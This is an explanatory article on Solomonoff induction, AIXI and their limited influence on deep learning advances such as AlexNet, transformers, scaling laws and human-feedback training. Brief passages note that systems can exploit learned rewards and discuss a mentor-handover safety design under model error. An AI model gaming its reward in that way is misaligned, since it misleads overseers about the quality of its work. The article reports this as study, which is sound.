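AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a sequence of actions earns the full reward, but the player in the records usually makes a mistake halfway through. AIQI learns that starting the sequence tends to end badly, so it avoids starting, even though it could have finished. AIXI can use the same records to learn how the environment works and then complete the sequence.

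Kim and Lee used context trees as AIQI's predictors and compared the agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI needed between two and twelve predictors and did better for the same computing time because it did no planning. To keep the runs short, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps and gave it as few as 40 sampled futures per action. In 2010, MC-AIXI-CTW had needed five million steps to play the poker game well, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can reach optimal play with far more computation. Their experiments show that dropping the planner saves time on toy problems, but they did not compare AIQI with any mainstream method, and they reused test problems from 16 years earlier.

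### AlexNot

Searching for short programs has produced better results outside this line of agents. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which solves ARC-AGI grid puzzles without a neural network. Cognitive science inspired its design, but it shares two features with Solomonoff induction. It looks for programs that compress the example grids, and it keeps a weighted range of answers instead of only the best one.

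AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps promising programs and varies them, whereas AIXItl would go through programs in order of length. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search using ideas that almost everyone understands, such as movement and counting. This built-in knowledge makes the search feasible but limits how general the system is.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. The top three entries in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% at about $0.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025), more than 5,000 times AlexNot's cost. The scores are not strictly comparable, because those entries were tested on private puzzles, whereas anyone developing a system can study the public ones.

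Case and Danger ran AlexNot alongside NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and together the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's own score of 24.03% came from a different set of puzzles, so the gain from adding AlexNot may be smaller than the gap between these figures. But if the two systems tend to solve different puzzles, explicit search is worth adding even where it is weaker on its own, especially when it costs almost nothing.

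In a related approach, Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* applies the same principle to neural networks. They trained a network only on the puzzle to be solved, aiming to compress that puzzle as far as possible. They cite Hutter's 2005 book and Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper among the earlier sources of the idea that compression is central to intelligence.

The best large language models solve far more of these puzzles than AlexNot does. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept whose reasoning people can read and check, and they do not recommend going back to AI without neural networks. They also adapted it to recover differential equations from small amounts of noisy data, which suggests the method works beyond grids. They offer only a design sketch for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

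## Why do the guarantees weaken when the ideal is approximated?

Solomonoff's error bound holds because the predictor gives every computable hypothesis some weight and calculates every prediction exactly. A program on a real computer has to ignore some hypotheses or get some predictions slightly wrong. Theorems show that the resulting loss of performance can be tiny on average but enormous in a particular environment. They also suggest that no efficient method can come close to the ideal on every data source, because such a method would break most modern cryptography.

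### How complex must a general predictor be?

Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered the more modest goal of learning every sequence that a program of at most n bits can print. In his sense, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg proved that even with unlimited data, time and memory, a predictor that meets this goal must itself be a program about n bits long.

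The proof takes any predictor p and, much as Putnam did, builds a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what p predicts, so p never learns it. A program for this sequence needs only p and a short instruction to flip p's output, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, so K(p) is at least n − c.

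Legg also described a predictor that almost meets this limit. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, which takes about n bits. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that number of them have printed far enough, then copies the first one that agrees with the data. The predictor uses the stored number to decide when to stop waiting for slow programs. No program can calculate this number for every n, because that would require working out which programs stop.

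Legg's second theorem is that in any consistent formal system, once n passes some threshold, no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Suppose there were such a proof for n = 10,000. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, and print the predictor. The program would need to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number 10,000, which might take 1,000 bits. But it would then be a 1,000-bit description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has no description much shorter than 10,000 bits. Legg estimated that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine, and concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

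These theorems limit deep learning less than they seem to. A program that trains a neural network on the data so far and then predicts the next symbol is itself a predictor, and it is usually far shorter than a description of the network it produces. If the program compresses to a million bits, it mispredicts every symbol of some sequence whose complexity is about a million bits. But generating each symbol of that sequence requires running the whole training program and choosing the opposite of its prediction. An opponent with a copy of the code could do this, but language and weather are not generated that way.

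The trained network is also a predictor, and its description may run to billions of bits, most of them derived from the training data, so Legg's limit constrains it little. Those bits describe regularities in the data, which are much more useful for the sequences people want to predict than the number Legg's own predictor stores. They don't include that number, since no collection of text contains it.

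Legg found that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to generate. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol, for all large enough n, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and uses the first one that matches those symbols to predict the next. For any sequence that somebody could actually produce, the obstacle is therefore computing time, not the length of the predictor's program. After only 50 symbols, this predictor may need $2^{102}$ steps, or about $5\times10^{30}$, for its next prediction, which would take 160,000 years on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second.

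### The cost of trying every program

In 1973, Leonid Levin published the best-known method for searching through all programs. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search solves it in roughly $2^{\ell}t$ steps.

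The factor $2^{\ell}$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program "up to a constant". If the best program is 20 bits long and takes one second, Levin search takes about 12 days. If it is 100 bits long and also takes one second, Levin search takes $4\times10^{22}$ years.

In 2002 Hutter published an algorithm that reduces the factor to five and works for any precisely specified problem. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the best proven time. But it also has an overhead that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and exceeds $10^{300}$ steps for a proof of 1,000 bits. AIXItl is impractical for much the same reason.

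Both methods reuse no work between programs. A program that recognises cats and one that recognises dogs may both begin by finding the edges in a picture, but each has to find them from scratch. A program that is nearly right also doesn't help find the right one. A neural network can compute the edges once and use them for both animals, and training improves the network in small steps.

Context tree weighting, the prediction method in MC-AIXI-CTW, also shares computation between its hypotheses. This is possible because its trees overlap in a known way, whereas arbitrary programs may have nothing in common.

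### Universal prediction and cryptography

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given an output, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define a time-limited version of universal prediction. An unknown program of at most s bits, which may use random numbers, runs for at most t steps and prints a sequence of blocks. For most blocks in the sequence, the predictor must use the earlier blocks to generate the next one with nearly the right probabilities. A predictor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of s, t and the other quantities in the task.

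Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that efficient universal prediction is possible essentially if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If a one-way function exists, a standard construction can use it to stretch a short secret key into a long stream of bits that no efficient predictor can predict noticeably better than by guessing. But the stream has a short description, namely the key plus the program that stretches it. With a 256-bit key and a 2,000-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor would have a total squared error of at most about 1,600, ignoring the machine constant, however long the stream ran.

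The other half uses the function that takes a program and its random numbers and returns the blocks they produce. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can run this function backwards. Given the blocks so far, the algorithm randomly picks a program and random numbers that would have produced them. Letting that program continue gives a suitable guess at the next block.

Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor comes close to the ideal on every source that is quick to run. This limit applies to predictors that must handle all such sources, including ones designed to be unpredictable. Goldberg and colleagues point out that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

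Their survey covers meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine an object's complexity. A typical problem is to decide whether any program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. The time limit makes this computable, since one can run every such program for t steps, but there may be no efficient method. In several settings, an efficient test that only distinguishes compressible strings from random ones is enough to build a learning algorithm.

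Some theorems about Kolmogorov complexity can fail when computation time is limited. One of them states that a string contains about as much information about a second string as the second contains about the first. Under a time limit, you can quickly multiply two large primes, but you may not be able to recover them from their product in the time available, even though the product determines them. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is not, by itself, an adequate foundation for efficient learning.

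### Predictors that are almost ideal

One shortcut is to predict from the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the guarantees for the two methods. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the full average has a total error of at most ln(1/w), on a measure similar to squared error. For the single most probable hypothesis, the limit is 21/w. With a starting weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit is about 14 for the full average and about 22 million for the single hypothesis. The single-hypothesis error reaches the order of 1/w in some examples, although Legg and colleagues note that it is much smaller in many important cases.

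Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove a similar result for approximations of any kind. They describe how close a predictor is to the ideal by a number η, which is its extra log loss in bits over the whole sequence, averaged over data drawn from the ideal's own mixture of environments. In an environment of complexity K, the approximation's total squared error is at most of order

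$$K+\eta\,2^{K}$$

The first term is the familiar bound for the ideal predictor. Approximation adds the second, and Li and Teng prove that this term is unavoidable in infinitely many environments.

An approximation with η = 0.000001 is extremely close to the ideal. If K = 100, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most about 70, but the second term is about $10^{24}$.

For example, suppose an environment prints a particular patternless string and then zeros forever. The ideal mixture gives the opening string a probability of about $2^{-100}$. The approximation is identical to the ideal except that, after this opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next N symbols. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of log loss, and only if the opening occurs, so together they add at most $N\times2^{-100}$ bits on average. If the total may be as large as one millionth of a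 bit, N can be about $10^{24}$, which is 40 million years of symbols at a billion a second. In the environment that prints this opening, each of the N predictions is a pure guess and adds ½ to the squared error.

The result is much better on average. If the environment is drawn at random from the prior, the approximation's expected squared error exceeds the ideal's by at most 0.69η, or 0.0000007. The two results are consistent because the bad environment's enormous error has a weight of only about $2^{-100}$ in the average.

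Real tasks do not come up in the proportions of any particular prior, so Li and Teng also consider the cases in between. They assume that no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training. The table gives their upper limits on the extra squared error relative to a predictor designed for the new proportions.

| C | Exact mixture | Approximation with η = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0000007 |
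| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| $10^{9}$ | 20.7 | 954 |
| $10^{12}$ | 27.6 | 702,000 |
| $2^{100}$ | 69.3 | $9\times10^{23}$ |

The approximation makes little difference until C approaches 1/η, which is a million here, but soon dominates beyond that point. The last row corresponds to using the predictor only in the bad environment.

If a 50-bit program can translate between two reference machines, switching from one to the other raises the exact predictor's bound by something of order 50. For the approximation, the switch may multiply η by as much as $4^{50}$, which brings back the $10^{24}$. The constant that is treated as harmless in the invariance theorem therefore matters much more when the predictor is inexact.

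An η of one millionth is also generous, because η is the total over the whole sequence. A predictor that loses a hundredth of a bit per symbol has an η of 10 after 1,000 symbols. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves that no single computable predictor can keep η below a fixed limit as the sequence gets longer. The proof uses a sequence built to make the predictor fail, much as in Legg's argument. If that sequence has weight w in the mixture, η eventually grows by at least 0.68w bits per symbol. For a predictor with a 1,000-bit program, w may be as small as about $2^{-1000}$, and growth at that minimum rate would be far too slow to notice.

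The worst cases involve predictors designed to fail in one place. These examples prove that a low average loss cannot rule out such failures, but they do not prove that trained networks have them.

### Agents that plan with an approximate model

An agent's actions determine which situations its model has to predict, and these may be rare in the training data. Suwandi measures this mismatch with κ, the largest ratio of how often the agent reaches a situation to how often that situation occurs in the training data. In the worst environments, the extra squared error is of order $\kappa\eta 2^{K}$. If an action appears in only one in 1,000 training runs and the agent always takes it, κ is 1,000 and the $10^{24}$ becomes $10^{27}$.

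The two kinds of rarity multiply fully only if the agent can already tell from its observations which environment it is in. If every possible environment looks the same up to the last prediction, the environment's rarity does not increase the penalty, which is of order κη.

Planning can lead an agent to choose the actions its model is wrong about. In a 20-step version of one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices and then either gets a reward or does not. Choosing "no" every time earns the reward a quarter of the time, and every other series earns it half the time. The model is correct except that it gives "no every time" a three-quarters chance of reward. Random choices would produce that series about once in a million runs, so the mistake adds less than 0.000001 bits to the log loss. But an agent that plans with the model picks that series every time, because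 it has the highest predicted chance of reward, and so gets the reward half as often as it could.

Suwandi also has a more encouraging result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and call a situation poorly covered if it occurs more than 1,000 times as often under a plan as in the training data. With η = 0.000001, the model's estimate of the plan's reward is wrong by at most 0.019 plus the probability that the plan enters a poorly covered situation. An agent can therefore plan well with an approximate model if its training data include the kinds of plan it will consider.

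Safety measures based on ideal predictions need similar care. Golden Handcuffs, a design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, hands control to a human mentor when the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold. When the expected reward is close to the threshold, an error in the model can change this decision. Raising the threshold by a calculated margin ensures that the approximate agent hands over control whenever the ideal agent would. But the two agents may still behave differently when neither hands over control. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the action that succeeds in each one fails in the other. An arbitrarily small error can then make the approximate agent choose the opposite action from the ideal agent, and fail in a world where the ideal agent succeeds.

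### Is the ideal still a useful guide?

Supporters of Solomonoff induction call it a gold standard that practical methods should approach. Sterkenburg compares this with philosophers' norms of perfect rationality, which people can't satisfy but might come closer to. He argues that the idea is neither a useful description of machine learning nor a guide for researchers.

He considers the description empty because it fits every computable predictor. Any such predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under a suitable choice of reference machine and time limit. It is enough to choose a machine on which no other program produces output within the limit.

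The idea of approximating Solomonoff's predictor is too weak to serve as advice. The predictor is distinctive because it learns every computable pattern, and any computable approximation loses that property. The theory does not specify which approximations are better or which reference machine to aim for. Sterkenburg thinks that little remains of the advice beyond the suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible.

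He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Supporters answer the complaint that the predictor is incomputable by pointing to approximations. They answer the complaint that the reference machine is arbitrary by pointing out that different machines' predictions converge when the source is computable. But two approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so supporters cannot rely on both answers.

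Sterkenburg found no way to rank approximations to the ideal. Li and Teng do not discuss Sterkenburg, but their average-case theorem offers one. It measures closeness to the ideal by log loss and guarantees that a predictor with a small η makes little extra error on average. Builders can compare two predictors even though they cannot run the ideal, because the difference between the predictors' expected log losses on the mixture equals the difference between their values of η.

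However, the theorem holds for any prior. If a language model's training data come from some mixture of sources, a low log loss guarantees good average predictions on that mixture, whether or not it resembles Solomonoff's. This is a good argument for training on varied data with log loss, but it doesn't depend on the universal prior.

The builder still has to decide what the mixture should contain. If an important family of tasks makes up a millionth of the training data, the guarantee for that family multiplies η by a million. Raising its share to 1% reduces the multiplier to 100. Li and Teng recommend this targeted sampling for important but rare tasks. Deciding which tasks qualify means choosing the learner's bias, which Sterkenburg thinks designers should do.

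## What guided the systems that advanced, and did universal intelligence theory play a part?

The researchers behind deep learning's main advances mostly tried to remove practical obstacles, such as small data sets, idle hardware and goals nobody could write down precisely. They relied on calculus, probability and a 1950s theory of sequential decisions. Universal intelligence theory reached their work indirectly, through a set of test games, an exploration method, a text file, one researcher's way of thinking about compression, and people who had studied the theory.

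### AlexNet

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and explained their reasoning in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Real objects vary so much that a program needs a huge number of examples to recognise them, and ImageNet had recently supplied 1.2 million. Learning from that many images takes a large network, and graphics chips had just become fast enough to train one. Training took five to six days on two chips, and the researchers expected better results simply from faster chips and bigger data sets.

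The network gives each label a probability, and training raises the average log-probability of the correct one. This is the same as minimising log loss, which deep learning researchers call cross-entropy. The backpropagation algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how the loss would change with each of the network's 60 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation had disappointed its supporters in the 1980s, and many researchers concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. According to a later prologue to the paper, the missing ingredients were labelled data and computing power.

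They also built in the knowledge that a pattern in an image looks much the same wherever it appears and that nearby pixels are related. They needed to do this because the labels held too little information to determine the network's 60 million weights. Each choice among 1,000 labels carries only about 10 bits, and all the labels together supplied some 12 million. To stop the network from memorising its examples, they also used dropout, which switches off half the neurons in two of the layers at random for each training image. They describe dropout as a way to average the predictions of an enormous number of networks that share weights, which takes little computation. Solomonoff's predictor also averages over hypotheses, but they chose averaging because combined models had done well on earlier tests.

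Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that DanNet, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image contests in 2011. This forerunner of AlexNet had a closer connection to the theory, because Hutter had worked in that laboratory and supervised Legg there. But like AlexNet, it was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation on graphics chips, and it did not use a universal prior.

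### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer, the network behind today's language models, mainly to make better use of hardware. As they explain in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the leading translation networks of the time read a sentence one word at a time. The calculation for the hundredth word had to wait for the ninety-ninth, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once was mostly idle. The transformer processes all the words in a training example together, and any word can draw directly on any other through an operation called attention:

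$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes a query, a key and a value for each word, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

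The division by $\sqrt d$ shows the kind of mathematics that guided the design. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a score that sums 64 of their products has a standard deviation of 8. Without dividing by 8, scores that large would make softmax give nearly all the weight to one word, and the gradients would become too small to train on.

The designers also trained the network to be slightly less certain of each correct word. This raised its log loss, but they kept the change because it improved the translations. The larger version set a record for a single model translating English into French after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

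### Scaling laws

By 2020, larger language models clearly did better, and laboratories wanted to know by how much, and how to divide a budget between a larger model and more training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. With plenty of data, the loss was proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where N is the number of weights, so doubling the model's size lowered the loss by about 5%. From these fits, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text for a tenfold increase in computing power.

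Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where L is the loss per token in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the cost of a finite model and of finite data. Computing cost is roughly proportional to N times D, so the best use of a budget is whatever split makes these two terms smallest in total. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three for ten times the computing power.

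Part of the disagreement came from how training runs end. Engineers make smaller weight changes towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues always planned these reductions for a long run and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with reductions planned for their own length, so more data seemed less useful than it was.

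To test the correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla for about the same computing cost as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The formula gives these figures for the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cost of finite model | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Cost of finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
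| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam of academic subjects, and Gopher scored 60%. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and others found mistakes in how Hoffmann's team had estimated the formula's constants, but their corrected fit still supported increasing model size and training data in about equal proportion.

These laws came from measurement. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules. Solomonoff's error bound limits the ideal predictor's total extra loss, but it doesn't predict a power law for neural networks or supply the exponents. In this case, practical results influenced the theory. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter started from the published curves and looked for a simple model that would produce them.

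### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards, has its own older theory. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. If an action in a game earns 1 point, the best next action is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.99, the first action is worth 10.9. If a deep Q-network estimates that value at 8, training moves the estimate towards 10.9.

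Bellman's equation and AIXI both assume that someone has already defined the reward. Defining it can be difficult even for simple machines. Hutter gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast of an elevator whose reward penalises the time people spend waiting for it. The elevator picks everyone up and never lets them out. If the penalty also covers time spent inside, the elevator may never visit the top floor, because the trip would delay the other passengers too much.

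Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare behaviour instead of writing down a reward. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A network learns to score clips so that the probability of preferring the first is

$$P(1\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total scores. A clip that scores one point more than another should win 73% of the time. Training minimises log loss on the human choices, and the scores then serve as rewards. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models, and its human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

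A learned reward can still be exploited, since a system may find answers that score well without being good. For mathematics and programming, developers can check the answer instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided learned rewards for this kind of training partly because they can be exploited. Its method samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two out of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An early version of the model went from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult high-school mathematics contest.

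In 2026 developers still trained large transformers to minimise log loss, tuned them with reinforcement learning, and let them use more computing power on harder questions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because chips improve 1.5-fold, spending rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. They attribute the gains in algorithms largely to many small changes. Their examples of AI achievements include a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Software can check much of this kind of work, which makes it well suited to training on checkable rewards.

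### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. The general methods he meant were search and learning, and his examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The prologue to the AlexNet paper makes a similar point about vision, where most experts had believed that a good system needed careful design by hand. A leading conference rejected a paper by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun and others on the grounds that a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

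The lesson fits the period from 2012 to 2022 well, but it leaves out a lot. Genewein and colleagues object that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from making the search more efficient. AlexNet also relied on assumptions about images. AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, is fully general and can use any amount of computing power, yet it is useless. A general method also has to improve with a practical amount of computing power, and Sutton's essay gives no way to tell in advance which methods will.

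### Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg's career is the most direct route from universal intelligence theory to mainstream AI. He wrote his thesis on AIXI and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes him as the link between his co-founder Demis Hassabis and a circle that included Hutter. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that his work on the theory clarified for him that intelligence means performing well across many different tasks. This is good evidence that the theory shaped his goals.

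Shane Legg based his confidence that general AI was achievable soon on reasoning that does not depend on AIXI. According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he formed that view around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable. He expected researchers to find such algorithms and, by the 2020s, to train models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

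Legg also told Patel that the success of language models was "very aligned" with his thesis. He reasoned that an extremely good sequence predictor already solves much of the problem of building a general agent. Language models do resemble what the thesis describes, but that doesn't show that it led anyone to build them. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Having Legg, an expert on ideal prediction, as a co-founder evidently gave DeepMind no lasting head start in scaling up prediction.

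A company like DeepMind would probably have existed without the theory, though perhaps with a less explicit aim, since according to the first of the two reviews, Hassabis had already settled on building general AI when he approached Legg. Legg thinks DeepMind may have sped things up a bit, but that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. He points out that ImageNet, which attracted so much investment, was somebody else's work.

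Human feedback is a second case where the theory's influence came through people. Legg was a co-author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, as was Jan Leike, whose doctoral thesis had examined AIXI's optimality. Leike later worked on OpenAI's version for language models. Both had spent years studying agents that pursue a given reward as well as possible, which plausibly made them worry about where the reward comes from. The technique came from earlier work on learning from preferences and a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, so other researchers could have arrived at it without AIXI.

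### The Atari games

The theory's influence on how researchers test agents is better documented. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) turned games for the Atari 2600 console into a standard test. The four researchers included Joel Veness, who had led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW. They wanted to evaluate agents on many tasks that nobody had designed for the purpose. The paper cites Hutter's 2005 book and Legg's thesis among earlier attempts to formalise general intelligence.

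DeepMind used the Atari games for its deep Q-network. Veness and Legg co-wrote the 2015 paper, which cites Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence when it describes a wide range of competence as a central goal of general AI. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented the result as the first general-purpose agent that could learn a wide variety of challenging tasks directly from raw pixels. The idea of scoring one agent on dozens of games therefore has a traceable connection to the universal intelligence measure, but the network and its training rule came from elsewhere. Researchers already held competitions in general game playing, so somebody would probably have built a similar test anyway, though perhaps later and not on Atari.

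A year later the theory's practical side contributed an actual component. Ordinary deep Q-networks made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. One remedy is to pay the agent a bonus for reaching situations it has seldom seen. But an exact screen hardly ever repeats, so counting visits is useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this by extracting a count from a predictor. If the predictor gives a screen probability ρ beforehand and ρ′ after seeing it once more, the implied count is

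$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For a predictor that simply counts, the formula gives the number of times a screen has been seen. A screen seen twice in ten steps has ρ = 2/10 and ρ′ = 3/11, which gives exactly 2. With a predictor that generalises, the formula also gives a positive count for a new screen that resembles familiar ones.

The predictor was related to context tree weighting, the method used in MC-AIXI-CTW, and came from earlier work by Veness, Hutter and others. It predicted each pixel from its neighbours. With the bonus, the agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level, compared with two without it.

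This is the clearest case of a tool passing from AIXI research into deep reinforcement learning. But context tree weighting was a data compression method from the 1990s, before AIXI existed, and novelty bonuses go against AIXI's own approach to exploration. The 2016 paper helped make exploration bonuses popular, but the field did not depend on context trees for long. By 2017 some of the same researchers had replaced them with a neural network and got better results. In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that DeepMind's Agent57 had learned to play all 57 games in the standard collection. Agent57 measured novelty with neural networks.

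### A Wikipedia file

The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006 to encourage smarter compression, also provided a standard benchmark for language models that predict one character at a time, though its founder may not have planned this. The benchmark is the prize's test file, enwik8, which contains the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. In 2013, Alex Graves used it to test a recurrent network, which reads text step by step, and reported 1.67 bits per character. A transformer reduced this to 0.99 in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 0.93 the same year without any training on the file.

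None of these results could have won the prize, because its rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up about three gigabytes at two bytes each, thirty times the size of enwik8. By 2017 the best prize entry had compressed enwik8 to 15.3 million bytes, including the program, or 1.22 bits per character. Counting the program fits the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, but it also steered competitors away from large networks, the approach that later succeeded.

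Language researchers used the file but ignored the prize's rules. They could easily have used something else, because several other text collections were available and Claude Shannon had estimated the bits per letter of English as early as 1951. The benchmark's origin is documented, but there is little sign that it changed which models people built.

### Sutskever and compression

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI three years after AlexNet, made the most interesting claim of influence. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, he tried to explain why unsupervised learning works, that is, why training a network on unlabelled data makes it better at tasks it was not trained for. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* dates his explanation to 2016. He told the audience that it had really affected how he thought about the subject.

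Sutskever's argument starts with two files. Suppose a good compressor reduces each file to 1,000 bits separately, but reduces the pair to 1,300 bits together. The files must then share 700 bits of structure, so someone who has already learned the first needs only 300 more bits for the second. If the first file is unlabelled text and the second is a task, learning to compress the text helps with the task. The best possible compressor would shrink every file to its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can run that compressor, but a large neural network can represent many small programs, and gradient descent searches among them. He therefore saw bigger networks as better approximations to this ideal compressor.

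Sutskever's example was iGPT, an OpenAI experiment from 2020. The team trained a transformer to predict the next pixel in an image, and better pixel prediction was accompanied by better features for recognising objects. Sutskever called it an expensive proof of concept. The result supports the link between prediction and useful learning, although a researcher could have run the experiment without knowing Kolmogorov's work.

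The evidence of influence here is a first-hand account from Sutskever, who directed research at OpenAI while it developed the GPT models, but he gave it seven years later. The original GPT papers from 2018 and 2019 give more ordinary reasons for the approach, such as the shortage of labelled data and the variety of tasks that appear in web text. Sutskever also acknowledged in the talk that one can explain GPT without the theory, since a model that learns what text tends to follow other text will naturally continue a pattern.

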